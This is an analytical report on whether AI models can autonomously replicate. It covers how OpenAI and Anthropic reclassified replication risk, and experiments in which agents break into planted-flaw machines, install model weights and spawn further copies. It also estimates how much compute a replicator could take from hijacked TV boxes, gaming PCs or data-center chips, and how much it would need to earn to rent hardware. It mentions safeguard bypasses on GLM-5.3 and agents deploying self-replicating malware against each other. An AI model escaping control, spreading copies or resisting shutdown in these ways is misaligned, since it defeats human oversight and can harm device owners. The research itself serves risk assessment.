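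According to The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*, Anthropic thought replicators would be hard to shut down because they have no central off switch, and that they would probably spread slowly. Digital Trends' *Anthropic warns of imminent self-replicating AI* reported that the researchers expected a future "awash with agents", including some that people don't control, but described this as a prediction that went beyond their experiments. Their expectation supports premise 4. A slow-spreading replicator that survives on television boxes for decades would still fit the nuisance view, but a model that quickly breaches data centers would be much harder to reconcile with it.

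### How OpenAI and Anthropic reclassified replication

Leading AI companies publish frameworks that link dangerous abilities to safeguards. Since 2023, two of these companies have made autonomous replication less prominent in their frameworks, although models have become much better at it.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) graded models from low to critical in four areas of risk. In one area, model autonomy, a model counted as critical if it could "profitably survive and replicate in the wild" with minimal human instruction, exfiltrate itself past current security, or do AI research without people. OpenAI reasoned that such a model would be very difficult to control and might adapt to attempts to shut it down. The company promised to develop a model further only if safeguards brought its risk down to high or below, so the ability to replicate could in principle have halted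 a model's development.

The revised version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), split model autonomy into three parts. AI self-improvement became a tracked category, with thresholds that trigger safeguards. ARA and long-range autonomy (the ability to carry out a long series of harmful actions without human direction) became research categories, which OpenAI studies but doesn't tie to such thresholds. OpenAI tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe and new, and its harm would be either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI said it moved ARA and long-range autonomy to research categories because their threat models, meaning the accounts of how they would lead to severe harm, were "not yet sufficiently mature", but it left open the option of tracking them later.

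OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The botnet that Amodei warned about would reach that level, so a replicator could cause severe harm by this definition without coming close to takeover. The two camps disagree about whether that harm would be impossible to remedy.

The new definition of ARA is also narrow. It covers a model that survives, replicates, resists shutdown, gathers resources and commits enough crimes to cause severe harm, but only if it does so without abilities from the tracked categories. A replicator that relied on advanced hacking would fall under cybersecurity instead. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI disclosed preliminary evidence that Astra, a model then in preparation, might reach the critical level in that category. So demoting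 ARA removed the threshold aimed at replication itself but left some safeguards against replicators in place.

Zvi Mowshowitz objected to the change in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. He thinks a company that defends only against moves it can describe in detail is bound to fail, especially with autonomous replication. He has a point, because a capable replicator might find a way to cause harm that nobody had described. But if a vague possibility were enough to justify tracking, a company would probably have to track almost everything.

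Resource acquisition does appear in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. Its highest tier for loss of control describes models that outperform the best human experts on most complex projects. Such models might, for example, gather resources and expand their capacity while people actively try to stop them. OpenAI calls these tiers exploratory, except for the risks tied to self-improvement.

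Anthropic began from a similar position. Its 2023 policy required the stricter safeguards of AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) if a model showed "early signs of autonomous self-replication ability", as quoted in *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) set thresholds for help with weapons and the automation of AI research. It also added an earlier checkpoint, the ability to do a wide range of software tasks that take two to eight hours. A parenthesis said autonomous replication might "warrant similar attention". Reaching the checkpoint would prompt further tests, and Anthropic aimed to have ASL-3 security ready, or nearly ready, by then.

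Anthropic's *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) called the rewrite a "more flexible and nuanced approach". The critique *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy* complained that the company had substantially changed the ASL-3 threshold without explaining why. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* objected that the old policy had aimed at containment, which covers both theft and models that exfiltrate themselves, while the new one dealt only with security.

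The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect in February 2026 sets thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, high-stakes sabotage and automated research, but none for replication. Anthropic said it redesigned the policy because of a collective action problem: if one developer pauses while others carry on with weak protections, the world may end up less safe. That explains why the company separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, but it has little to do with replication.

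The sabotage threshold comes close to the skeptics' main concern. It applies to AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have access to sensitive assets, above all inside AI companies, where they could manipulate their successors' training. Anthropic's 2026 thresholds include one for misaligned models in trusted roles but none for escaped models. This is consistent with its October warning, because anyone can build a replicator from another developer's open-weight model, and no threshold for Anthropic's own models would prevent that.

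### Questions that divide the views

Most of the disagreement comes down to a handful of factual questions:

- **Copying:** Can a model get a working copy of itself onto an ordinary machine that nobody has prepared for it?
- **Hijacked compute:** How many useful copies could poorly secured devices run, and how capable would they be?
- **Money:** Can a copy earn more than its chips cost to rent, once the people it cheats and the companies it pays begin to react?
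- **Growth and removal:** Would copies multiply faster than defenders delete them, and would governments make the effort before the damage was severe?
- **Improvement:** Would escaped models keep pace with the models defending against them, and would a slowdown at the leading companies change that?
- **Motive:** When models reach outside systems, do they try to survive and spread, or do they just carry on with the task they were given?
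- **Power:** What could a surviving population do with money and computing power that would give it control over people?

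## Whether a model can copy itself to other machines unaided

Researchers have tested AI agents on parts of the replication process since 2023, and later tests generally leave more of the work to the model. But every test has made at least one step easier than it would be outside a laboratory, so a success rate means little unless you know which steps were made easier.

### The early tests

In April 2025, UK AISI published RepliBench, a set of 86 tasks in 20 families that test the steps of replication separately. Where possible, the institute used simulated payment processors and cloud providers. It tested five leading models. The best did well at obtaining computing power, including navigating a cloud provider's interface, but struggled to replicate onto a machine and keep their access to it. UK AISI concluded that the models did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication but were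 improving rapidly.

One of them, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 families, according to Air and colleagues. The scoring was generous, because the model got ten attempts at each task and needed only one success. A model that succeeds on 7% of its attempts would score above 50% on that measure. Allowing ten attempts is fair only if a replicating model can fail without alerting the machine's owner. The institute's measurements of replication ability rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025.

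A month before RepliBench, a team at Fudan University in Shanghai reported that 11 of 32 AI systems could copy themselves. The systems had to complete the whole installation, not just isolated parts of it. But the team told them to replicate and gave them direct access to the destination, so they didn't have to break into anything. Air and colleagues note that a model with 32 billion parameters succeeded 70% of the time under those conditions.

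BGR's *AI can now replicate itself* describes an earlier Fudan study of two larger models. In ten trials, one from Meta made a separate, working copy of itself 50% of the time and one from Alibaba 90% of the time. With so few trials, a true rate anywhere from about 24% to 76% could easily have produced the Meta result. The agents dealt with missing files and software conflicts without help, sometimes by restarting the system. A critic pointed out that the job took only about 30 steps of writing code and typing commands, which language models already did well. Still, the study made it hard to argue that installation alone was beyond ordinary models.

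### Palisade adds a break-in

In Palisade Research's tests, published in May 2026, the model had to break into a target system before it could copy anything. Most runs used two sealed-off environments on one server. One held the agent and a set of weights, and the other held a website with a single planted security flaw. Palisade gave the agent a prompt with the name of the target and instructions to break in, find login details and install a full copy of the model and its harness, and nobody helped it after that.

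The headline result is that success rose from 6% with Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, to 81% with Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. OpenAI's models went from 0% to 33% between August 2025 and March 2026. The stage-by-stage counts in Air and colleagues show where runs failed:

| Model | Runs without a refusal | Took full control of the target | Got the weights onto it | Started a working copy |
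|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 36 | 36 | 8 | 2 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 37 | 32 | 6 (16%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 35 | 35 | 29 (81%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B (open-weight) | 47 | 30 | 9 | 9 (19%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B (open-weight) | 48 | 28 | 27 | 16 (33%) |

The oldest Claude model took full control of the target every time, so the rise to 81% came from getting better at ordinary system administration (moving a very large file and getting inference software to work), not from better hacking. The most common objection to these tests is that the targets were too easy to hack, which does inflate the success rates but can't explain the improvement.

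A more serious problem is that only the open-weight models in the table copied themselves. The Claude and GPT models run on their companies' servers and have no access to their own weights, so Palisade had them install the weights of Qwen3.5-122B instead. If Claude Opus 4.6 spread this way, the machine it took over would be running Qwen, and the next break-in would have roughly Qwen's 19% chance of success.

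The percentages also leave out refusals. Qwen3.5-122B refused in 77 of 124 runs, and counting those as failures cuts its success rate from 19% to 7%. GPT-5.4's falls from 33% to 15%. Leaving refusals out makes sense if the worry is someone launching a worm on purpose, since they can reword the request or train the refusals away.

Air and colleagues then tested whether a copy could make further copies. In the controlled version, Qwen3.5-122B succeeded 19% of the time against the first target, 9% against the second and 6% against the third. The targets had different flaws, so the decline doesn't necessarily mean the copies got worse. At those rates, a copy would need an average of 5 to 16 attempts to produce one successor. In most of these runs, the researchers restarted the agent from a saved state at each stage. When the agent had to launch its successor itself, it produced a working copy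 in 2 of 32 runs.

The most impressive demonstration used four rented machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. The researchers started Qwen3.6-27B on the Canadian machine with one prompt, which contained no attack code and nothing about later targets. The model broke into the second machine, copied its weights, harness and prompt there, and started the new copy. That copy did the same to the third machine, and the next copy did the same to the fourth. The whole chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes. This was a single demonstration, so it gives no success rate. The researchers had also set up each machine so that the name in the prompt led to the next one, and every target had a chip powerful enough to run the model.

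Air and colleagues list other ways they made the task easier. Each target had one simple flaw, had no firewall or intrusion detection, and stored its login details where real websites rarely keep them. They suspect that the main bottleneck outside the laboratory would be finding machines with suitable chips that a model could reach and break into. They didn't test that search.

### A worm on a simulated office network

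Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, tested a worm that searched for its own targets, though only within one network. The team, based mainly at the University of Toronto, built 33 virtual machines that imitated an organization's Linux servers, Windows computers and small connected devices. The worm started on one additional machine with no information about the network's layout, software or flaws. It used an open-weight model from 2025 that fits on a single data-center chip.

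The team ran the experiment 15 times, for seven days each, without human help. On average, the worm took full control of 23 of the 33 machines and started a copy of itself on about 20, or 61.8% of the 33. Some chains of copies reached seven generations. Individual break-in attempts succeeded only 44% of the time, but when one copy failed, others could try the same machine.

In the main runs, however, the worm copied its harness but not the model, and no infected machine ran a language model. A pool of 30 chips outside the simulated network ran the model for all 15 runs. Each copy sent its requests back along the chain to the first machine, which forwarded them to the pool. Guan and colleagues argue that the worm has no single point of failure, because a copy that loses one source of inference can switch to another. The design allows this, but in the main runs, disconnecting the first machine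 would apparently have cut off every copy.

The team separately tested whether the agent could install the model, using the five machines that were supposed to have GPUs, and this time gave it the administrator passwords. In 68.8% of 32 attempts, the agent started the model on the new machine and launched a copy that used it. It succeeded in 93.8% of attempts when it only had to launch a copy that relied on the shared pool. Installing the model is harder than installing the harness, but feasible.

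People had also built a lot of help into the worm beforehand. Palisade used general-purpose harnesses, whereas the Toronto harness divides each attack into phases, keeps organized notes and supplies advice suited to the situation. It also includes ready-made tools for copying the worm, because the model kept making mistakes when it tried to write the installation commands itself. With those tools, the model launched copies on 88% of the machines it had taken over. Relying on ready-made tools matters little for a worm built by criminals, who could build similar tools and send them along with every copy, but a model that escaped on its own would first have to write them.

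Guan and colleagues tested their worm on a network where every machine had at least one planted flaw, none had antivirus software or an active firewall, and each could reach all the others. They call this layout a worst case for the defender. Even so, the worm needed about five days to reach half the network, because each target took hundreds of calls to the model. The researchers also left out features that would help the worm hide, so the experiment doesn't show how it would do against someone trying to find it.

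Three machines had flaws that became public in April and May 2026, after the model's training data ended. With published information about these flaws in its library, the worm took full control in 41 of 67 attempts. This bears on the skeptics' argument that replicators fall behind, because it shows that a replicator with old weights can still exploit new flaws if it can get what others have written about them.

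### Anthropic's tests on other hardware

Anthropic's October experiments used cheaper and more varied hardware and tested installation and spreading separately. For installation, Zhou and Freeman found that a 9-billion-parameter model could get inference running on 8 of 9 types of hardware. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers*, these included small Nvidia boards, Macs, Intel servers, a gaming PC and one of Google's own AI chips. This is probably the strongest evidence for the "adaptation" in ARA, since makers of older botnets had to do this work by hand. Michael Bailey, the botnet researcher, agreed in Engadget that automating it would be new, but he didn't think Anthropic had shown it "in a compelling way".

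To test spreading, the team used eight cloud machines that imitated Android devices. An agent had to move from one to the next, transfer files and start an inference server on each. With GLM-5.2 making the decisions, the agent reached all eight in four of five trials and seven in the other. No other open-weight model in the test completed the sequence unless GLM-5.2 directed the work. The smaller models had a way to ask a larger one for help, but couldn't make good use of it.

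The break-in used a maintenance connection that required no password. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Anthropic alerte sur des IA capables de se copier seules* (2026) reports that Anthropic describes the result as an upper bound on real-world success for that reason. The break-in was therefore less realistic than Palisade's, although the devices were more like a botnet's usual victims than Palisade's servers were.

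GLM-5.2 didn't copy itself either. It has 744 billion parameters and takes up more than a terabyte, far too much for the imitation devices, so it ran on a separate server and installed a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, on each device. The small models didn't direct the spread, so it would have stopped if someone had switched off GLM-5.2's server. Tom's Hardware rightly objects that this doesn't show a small model replicating by itself on household devices. Anthropic also ran one larger model across 15 real television boxes, but that tested what such hardware can run, not whether a model can copy itself.

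According to Anthropic, as reported by La Nouvelle Tribune, the smallest model that can carry out the whole sequence is still larger than the largest model the devices can run. Anthropic projects that this gap could close by the end of 2026. It bases that date on past gains on an index of general AI ability, and so assumes that skill at replication will rise along with general ability. Chris Canal of EquiStamp told Engadget that he would have guessed the summer of 2027.

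This is compatible with Palisade's results, because the two tests set different conditions. Palisade gave Qwen3.6-27B, which is below Anthropic's 30-billion-parameter line, powerful servers running standard Linux. The model copied itself across three machines in a row, but it still failed in two-thirds of the ordinary runs. Anthropic tested whether small models could replicate reliably on unfamiliar devices. Together, the tests suggest that small models can already replicate some of the time on hardware that suits them, but that cheap household devices are still too hard.

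### What stronger models would change

Most of these break-ins used flaws that researchers had planted or access they had left open, but newer models weaken that objection. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3, an open-weight successor to Anthropic's test model, can build complete exploits by itself. Anthropic had announced that ability in one of its own models only five months earlier, and had restricted access to that model. In simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time.

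Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that the security company Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 multistage attacks on simulated networks, partly modeled on real incidents. The model completed three of them at least once each, the best result Irregular had seen from an open-weight model. Separate tests of finding flaws in open-source code were less clear, because the model drew on code memorized in training in about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined. But the OpenAI agents that got into Hugging Face in 2026 were attacking a real company, so that case is hard to dismiss as an exercise with planted flaws.

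I would expect this objection to keep losing force against neglected machines, but not against well-defended ones.

A score of 3 out of 13 scenarios is still low, and defenders can use the same models to find and repair flaws. Bailey thinks misbehaving agents will "have a hard time" against hardened devices.

A model that gets better at hacking still needs machines with suitable chips. Guan and colleagues estimate that Nvidia shipped 15 to 20 million data-center GPUs in four years, most of them with enough memory for the model in their worm. But Air and colleagues point out that only a small fraction of the servers reachable from the internet have such chips. A replicator would have to find those servers, or get inside an organization's network and look for GPUs there. Small models are also getting better, and Qwen3.6-27B is already small enough for a top gaming card, which adds many home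 computers to the possible targets.

Another common objection is that researchers told the models to replicate. This matters little for a worm that people launch, since they would give it the same instructions, but it matters a great deal for a model acting on its own. Greater ability doesn't show that a model would try to replicate without being told. UK AISI saw no spontaneous attempts at replication in its evaluations while measured ability rose from 5% to 60%, according to Air and colleagues. The closest thing to a counterexample comes from an Anthropic experiment in which three Claude agents had conflicting goals for rewriting a shared program. SecurityWeek's *Conflicting Test Goals Pushed Claude Agents to Deploy Self-Replicating Malware* reports that they used self-replicating malware against one another. That malware was ordinary code, not a copy of Claude's weights, but its use suggests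 that agents may replicate as a tactic when it helps with another task.

### The size of the file

A traditional worm is tiny, but a replicator that carries its own weights has to send many gigabytes to every machine that will run the model. Tom's Hardware argues that this traffic would be very easy to detect. The table gives the shortest possible transfer times, calculated as file size divided by connection speed. The smallest file assumes heavy compression, to half a byte per weight.

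| File | At 1 gigabit per second (a fast server) | At 20 megabits per second (a typical slow home upload) |
|---|---|---|
| 14 GB (27 billion parameters, heavily compressed) | 2 minutes | 1.5 hours |
| 119 GB (Qwen3.5-122B in Palisade's tests) | 16 minutes | 13 hours |
| 1 TB (slightly less than GLM-5.2) | 2.2 hours | 4.6 days |

The size of the file hardly slows a replicator moving between data centers, but someone might notice the transfer. Air and colleagues think they often wouldn't, because companies that work with AI move files like these all the time, and the agents in their tests used several methods to move them. They add that each replication took 30 to 60 minutes, while the median company takes 10 days to detect an intruder. That comparison is probably too favorable to the replicator, because the 10-day figure covers intrusions in general, and few intruders send 100 gigabytes to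 each machine they enter. In an ordinary office network, a transfer of that size followed by a GPU running at full load would stand out to anyone who was watching.

An agent can spread without sending its weights to every new machine. In some of Palisade's runs, the agent downloaded the weights from Hugging Face's public site without the researchers suggesting it. The infected machine then doesn't have to send the file, although the new one still has to receive it. The Toronto design reduces data transfer further, because only machines with GPUs need the weights and the rest hold just the harness. But all the other copies then depend on a few machines, which defenders can look for.

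Stronger models only partly weaken this objection. As small models improve, a given level of skill fits into a smaller file, so a replicator as capable as today's will be easier to move in a year or two. But the best models will probably still be very large, so a replicator that is hard to notice will have to be weaker than the models its pursuers have.

### Which steps researchers have combined

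The table shows how much of the copying process each experiment combined. It leaves out RepliBench, which tests the steps separately, and Anthropic's hardware test, which covers only installation.

| Experiment | Who finds the target? | Is there a break-in? | What ends up on the new machine? | What directs the next copy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fudan | Researchers | No, direct access | The model's own weights | The new copy, but with no clear success rate |
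| Palisade, open-weight models | Researchers | Yes, through a planted flaw | The model's own weights | The new copy |
| Palisade, Claude and GPT | Researchers | Yes, through a planted flaw | Another model's weights | Not tested |
| Toronto, main runs | The worm, within one network | Yes, through planted flaws | The harness only | The shared model outside the network |
| Toronto, GPU test | Researchers | No, passwords supplied | The model's own weights | Not tested |
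| Anthropic, network test | The agent, among eight prepared devices | No, the connection was open | A smaller model's weights | GLM-5.2 on its separate server |

Of these experiments, Palisade's open-weight runs come closest to full replication, because only in them did a model break into a machine, install its own weights there and leave a copy that went on to do the same. The Toronto worm found its own targets but did not carry its model with it. No model in the table's experiments searched for suitable machines, broke in and installed itself in one continuous run. However, Zhou and Freeman cite earlier work in which AI agents scanned their network, broke in and copied model weights to another machine across a GPU cluster.

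The experiments also never required a replicator to pay for its own computing power or face defenders who were trying to remove it, and they never required a hosted model to steal its own weights first. There is therefore good evidence that an open-weight model can copy itself onto a vulnerable machine with the right chip, but much less evidence about how often it would find such a machine.

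## How many copies hijacked devices could run

Machines with data-center chips are hard for a replicator to find, while badly secured household devices are common. But these devices are very weak computers, so a replicator that took over millions of them would have far less computing power than one might expect from their number.

### Memory, speed and delay

A model runs at a practical speed only if its weights fit in the computer's working memory. The space they take up equals the number of parameters times the bytes used to store each one. At two bytes per parameter, a common format, a 9-billion-parameter model takes up 18 gigabytes. Compressing the weights to one byte or half a byte per parameter saves space but makes the model somewhat less accurate. The table covers two small models from Anthropic's October experiments and GLM-5.2, which stands in for a frontier-size model.

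| Model | Two bytes per parameter | One byte | Half a byte | TV boxes needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B (9 billion parameters) | 18 GB | 9 GB | 4.5 GB | 6 |
| Gemma 4 26B (26 billion) | 52 GB | 26 GB | 13 GB | 15 |
| GLM-5.2 (744 billion) | 1,488 GB | 744 GB | 372 GB | 430 |

The last column assumes that each box holds the same share as in Anthropic's test, about 1.7 billion parameters. The boxes in that test had 4 GB of memory, which Tom's Hardware calls a relative luxury for such cheap devices. The operating system uses some of that memory, as does the model's record of the text it is working on, which grows with the text's length. The 9-billion-parameter model needs 4.5 GB even at half a byte per parameter, so someone would have to compress it further or split it between boxes, although Infobae's *Gusanos de IA que viven en electrodomésticos* (2026) counts it among the models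 that fit on a TV box.

Speed is a separate limit, because a language model writes one token (about three-quarters of an English word) at a time, and for each token the chip has to read all the weights it will use. Gemma 4 26B is a mixture of experts, a design that uses only some of the weights for each token. It uses about 4 billion, or 2 GB at half a byte each. A device that reads 5 GB a second could therefore write at most 2.5 tokens a second, however fast its processor. An H100 reads more than 3,000 GB a second.

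Splitting a model across devices solves the memory problem but adds delay. Each device does its part of the calculation and passes the result to the next, and the model can't start a new token until the last device has finished the previous one. Adding devices therefore makes room for a larger model without speeding up text generation.

### Fifteen TV boxes

Anthropic's team bought 15 off-brand Android TV boxes for about $55 each and connected them on one local network. The researchers split Gemma 4 26B among the boxes and installed it themselves, putting two layers (successive stages of the model's calculation) on each. Together the boxes produced 0.39 tokens a second, so a 100-word message would take almost six minutes.

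Boxes in different homes would be slower. If each of the 15 transfers took an extra 50 milliseconds over the internet, every token would take another 0.75 seconds, and output would fall from 0.39 to about 0.30 tokens a second, which is tolerable. For GLM-5.2, however, the same delay on 430 transfers would add more than 21 seconds to every token, on top of the calculation time.

Unreliable devices could be a bigger problem. If each box is switched on and connected 95% of the time, all 15 are available together only 46% of the time (0.95 to the fifteenth power). Unplugging one box would stop the copy that was using it until another box took over its layers. A replicator could keep spare boxes ready, but it would then run fewer copies. 华尔街见闻's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that unplugging any one box would make no difference to the network, which is true of a botnet with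 millions of devices.

### A botnet the size of Kimwolf

Anthropic based its estimate of what a large fleet could do on Kimwolf, a real botnet that controlled over two million devices at its peak, most of them cheap Android TV boxes. According to Volný, a Czech news site, some of those boxes shipped with a maintenance connection open to anyone. The unprotected entry point in Anthropic's network trial was a simplification, but some devices in people's homes do have one.

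If every group of 15 boxes runs one copy of Gemma 4 26B, the calculation is:

- 2,000,000 devices ÷ 15 = about 133,000 copies
- 133,000 copies × 0.39 tokens a second = about 52,000 tokens a second

Yet 华尔街见闻 gives the total as 80,000 tokens a second, or 0.60 for each copy. That is about 50% more than 0.39, and the article doesn't explain the difference. Perhaps 0.39 is the speed for a single piece of text. While one box calculates, the other 14 are mostly idle, so a group that worked on several texts at once could produce more in total without finishing any of them sooner.

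Anthropic estimated that the botnet's combined output would equal that of at most about 40 H100s. That fits 80,000 tokens a second if one H100 produces 2,000, whereas 52,000 tokens a second would equal only 26 H100s. The discrepancy hardly matters, because either result is tiny for two million computers. At the rental prices Palisade reported, 40 H100s cost $100 to $160 an hour, so a small business could rent as much computing power as the whole botnet would supply.

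### Compared with the world's AI chips

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates that companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025 and that about 16 million of them were in operation. The TV-box fleet would increase the operating total by one part in 400,000.

Its share would be smaller now. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian news report on Epoch's latest figures, says the peak computing power of all AI chips sold to date grew 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026. At that pace, the 20 million would have grown to about 32 million by mid-2026. Capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold, mostly because of new Nvidia chips. By Epoch's model, one of these, the GB300, can handle as much agent work as eight H200s, and the H200 is an improved H100. Five GB300s should therefore at least match two million TV boxes.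 In a check with a real model, the GB300 reached only about half its predicted output, so matching the boxes could take ten, which would still fill only a small part of one rack.

The largest AI data center operating in September 2026, Colossus 2, had an estimated 946 megawatts of power for its computers, according to Epoch AI's ranking that month. Epoch AI also estimated that OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts in 2025 corresponded to 1.7 million H100-equivalents. At that ratio, Colossus 2 has about 850,000 H100-equivalents, 21,000 times the botnet's 40. Matching it would take more than 40 billion TV boxes, about five for every person alive.

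These comparisons are rough, because Epoch's H100-equivalents measure peak calculating speed, whereas Anthropic's figure of 40 is based on how much text the boxes can produce. Data centers also differ in how much computing they get from a megawatt. But the gap is so large that the botnet would still be an insignificant source of computing power even if the comparisons were off by a factor of ten.

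### What slow copies could do

A copy running at 0.39 tokens a second would write about 34,000 tokens, or 25,000 words, a day. This is enough for work that divides into many small, independent pieces, such as writing scam messages. At 200 words a message, each copy could write about 125 a day, and the whole fleet nearly 17 million. The real number would be lower, since the copies would also have to read replies and work out what to say, but fraud at that volume could still hurt a lot of people.

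The copies would do much worse at long tasks in which each step depends on the previous one. Tom's Hardware reports Anthropic's estimate that, at the speed of these boxes, Gemma would need 71 to 150 hours to get inference running on a new device, and the smaller Qwen3.5-9B would need 28 to 51 hours. At 0.39 tokens a second, Gemma would write roughly 100,000 to 210,000 tokens in that time. A model running at 50 tokens a second in a data center would write as many in 33 to 70 minutes. A thousand more copies wouldn't speed up such a task, because each step needs the result of the one before. A slow copy would also do badly against a person who could change passwords and close connections before it had generated its next step.

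Training a better model would be harder still. It takes several times as much memory as running one, and the devices would have to exchange far more data over their home connections.

But much of the harm that botnets do requires no AI. In 2016 criminals used Mirai to flood Sony's PlayStation Network with traffic, and Sony estimated that it lost about $2.7 million in revenue, according to Engadget. The attack relied on the devices' internet connections rather than their computing power, so two million TV boxes could do the same without running a model. A model would help mainly by working out how to get into unfamiliar devices and what to do when something failed, and ordinary code could handle the rest. Tom's Hardware suggests such a hybrid, in which most infected devices wouldn't need to run a model continuously. The slow speed would then matter less, because the worm would need the model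 only occasionally.

Ciaran Martin, the former British cybersecurity chief, said in Global News' *Rogue AI models could self-replicate in your smart ovens or TVs* (2026) that running a small model on cheap televisions "does not a security crisis make". The figures for computing power support him. In the same article, Zhengxiong Li, a computer scientist at the University of Colorado Denver, worried that an AI worm could improvise ways to hijack devices and, like Anthropic, thought there might be no single place to shut it down. That is a fair reason to doubt that the botnet would be easy to remove, but its computing power would still equal only that of 40 H100s.

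Martin's objection would weaken if household hardware improved enough. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Warns Of AI 'Worms' Spreading Across Smart Gadgets* (2026), Anthropic's researchers called their estimate rough because it was based on one type of gadget and one past botnet. They expect everyday devices to become more powerful while the models needed for replication get smaller. TechRadar's *AI model 'self-replication' is only months away, Anthropic says* notes that some newer security cameras and videoconferencing systems already contain chips designed to run small models.

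The fleet could also be larger than Kimwolf. The Irish Times' *Anthropic warns rogue AI agents may soon hijack your smart TV* (2026) quotes Anthropic's view that agents may be "much more willing than human attackers" to put effort into compromising such devices. A replicator with ten times as many devices as Kimwolf, each ten times as fast, would have the equivalent of 4,000 H100s. That is a lot of computing power for a criminal group, but less than half a percent of Colossus 2.

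Gaming computers would raise the total much faster. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a top gaming card, has 24 GB of memory, so it can hold the compressed 26-billion-parameter model without splitting it. It reads its memory about 30% as fast as an H100. On that basis, 100,000 such cards might do the work of 30,000 H100s, or 750 times as much as the whole TV-box fleet. A replicator would get only part of this, because people switch their computers off, use them for games and notice when they slow down. Even so, Anthropic's estimate of 40 H100s for TV boxes shouldn't be read as an upper limit for all home hardware.

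### Hijacked data-center chips

If two million TV boxes equal 40 H100s, one H100 equals 50,000 boxes, and a server with eight H100s equals 400,000. A replicator that got into even a few such servers would have little reason to run models on TV boxes. It could use the weak devices for spreading and have the servers do the reasoning for them, as CleverHans Lab describes for the Toronto worm.

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The other 29% would be about 5.8 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by then.

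Chinese organizations have a large part of that remainder. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates their share at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, reliable only to within an order of magnitude. This includes chips abroad that Chinese users access remotely, some of which may belong to the five American companies, so subtracting all 2.8 million leaves at least 3 million elsewhere if the estimate is right. Some of these belong to specialist cloud companies and to AI developers such as xAI, which owned most of the computing power it used. Epoch AI assigns a significant minority of the world total to "Other" customers, who are outside all of these groups and are not fully broken down.

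A chip's owner is only a loose guide to how well the chip is protected. Some smaller owners probably guard their machines as carefully as Google does. And the big cloud companies rent their chips out, so a thief with a customer's password can use them without defeating the company's security. We therefore can't assume that all 5.8 million chips are open to hijacking, or that the rest are safe.

Even 1% of the 5.8 million would be 58,000 H100-equivalents, about 1,450 times the TV-box fleet and enough to run 29,000 copies of the model that Palisade ran on two H100s. One skeptic forecasts that rogue agents will never hold more than 1% of the world's inference computing power, and the TV boxes fall far short of that share. To reach 1% of all AI chips, a replicator would need about 3.4% of those outside the five companies, or would have to steal chips from the five.

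Attackers have stolen data-center computing time before, usually to mine cryptocurrency. In 2020 intruders broke into supercomputers at several European research centers, apparently for this purpose. In 2024 the security company Oligo reported that attackers were mining on exposed servers running Ray, a program for spreading AI jobs over many machines. In November 2025 it described a new version of the campaign that spread by itself between groups of servers. Ordinary malware can therefore already move between the kind of machines a self-replicating AI could use.

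The scale of such theft is much less certain. In the worst thefts of access to hosted models, the bill reached $1 million. At $2.50 to $4 an hour for an H100, $1 million would rent roughly 350 to 550 chips for a month. The thieves probably used fewer, because companies charge more for a hosted model than the chips cost them. That range is about ten times the TV-box fleet but far below 58,000.

Anthropic has not tested a model against a commercial data center either. According to The Korea Times, the company warned that future systems could target data-center processors but said its experiments had not demonstrated replication through such facilities. The 58,000 H100-equivalents a replicator might take would rent for $3.5 million to $5.6 million a day, so their owners would have a strong reason to investigate the loss.

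## Whether copies could earn enough to rent computing power

A replicator with a steady income could rent good hardware instead of hijacking chips that their owners would eventually want back. As long as it paid its bills, it wouldn't have to fight anyone for the hardware. Whether it could grow this way depends on how much a copy can earn per hour and how much an hour of computing costs.

### The break-even condition

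A copy can sustain itself if it earns at least as much per hour as its chips cost to rent. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a study of AI agents that could pay for their own operation, sets a stricter condition, that expected income must cover inference, outside tools, servers and storage, transaction fees, and whatever the agent wastes on failed attempts. The figures below count only chip rental, so they somewhat understate what a copy would need to earn.

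To reproduce, a copy must also earn enough surplus to set up another copy. Suppose the surplus has to cover the new copy's first week of rent, which gives it time to find work. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) lists hourly rents on November 28 of $2.95 for an H100 and $6.88 for an H200, which has more memory. One H100 can hold Qwen3.6-27B, the small model that copied itself across four countries in Palisade's demonstration. GLM-5.2, at one byte per parameter, needs 744 GB of memory, which is too much for eight H100s but fits on a server with eight H200s.

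| | Small model (Qwen3.6-27B) | Frontier-size model (GLM-5.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | One H100 | Eight H200s |
| Income per hour needed to survive | $2.95 | $55.04 |
| Rent per year | $25,800 | $482,000 |
| First week's rent for a new copy | $496 | $9,250 |
| Income per hour needed to reproduce every four weeks | $3.69 | $68.80 |

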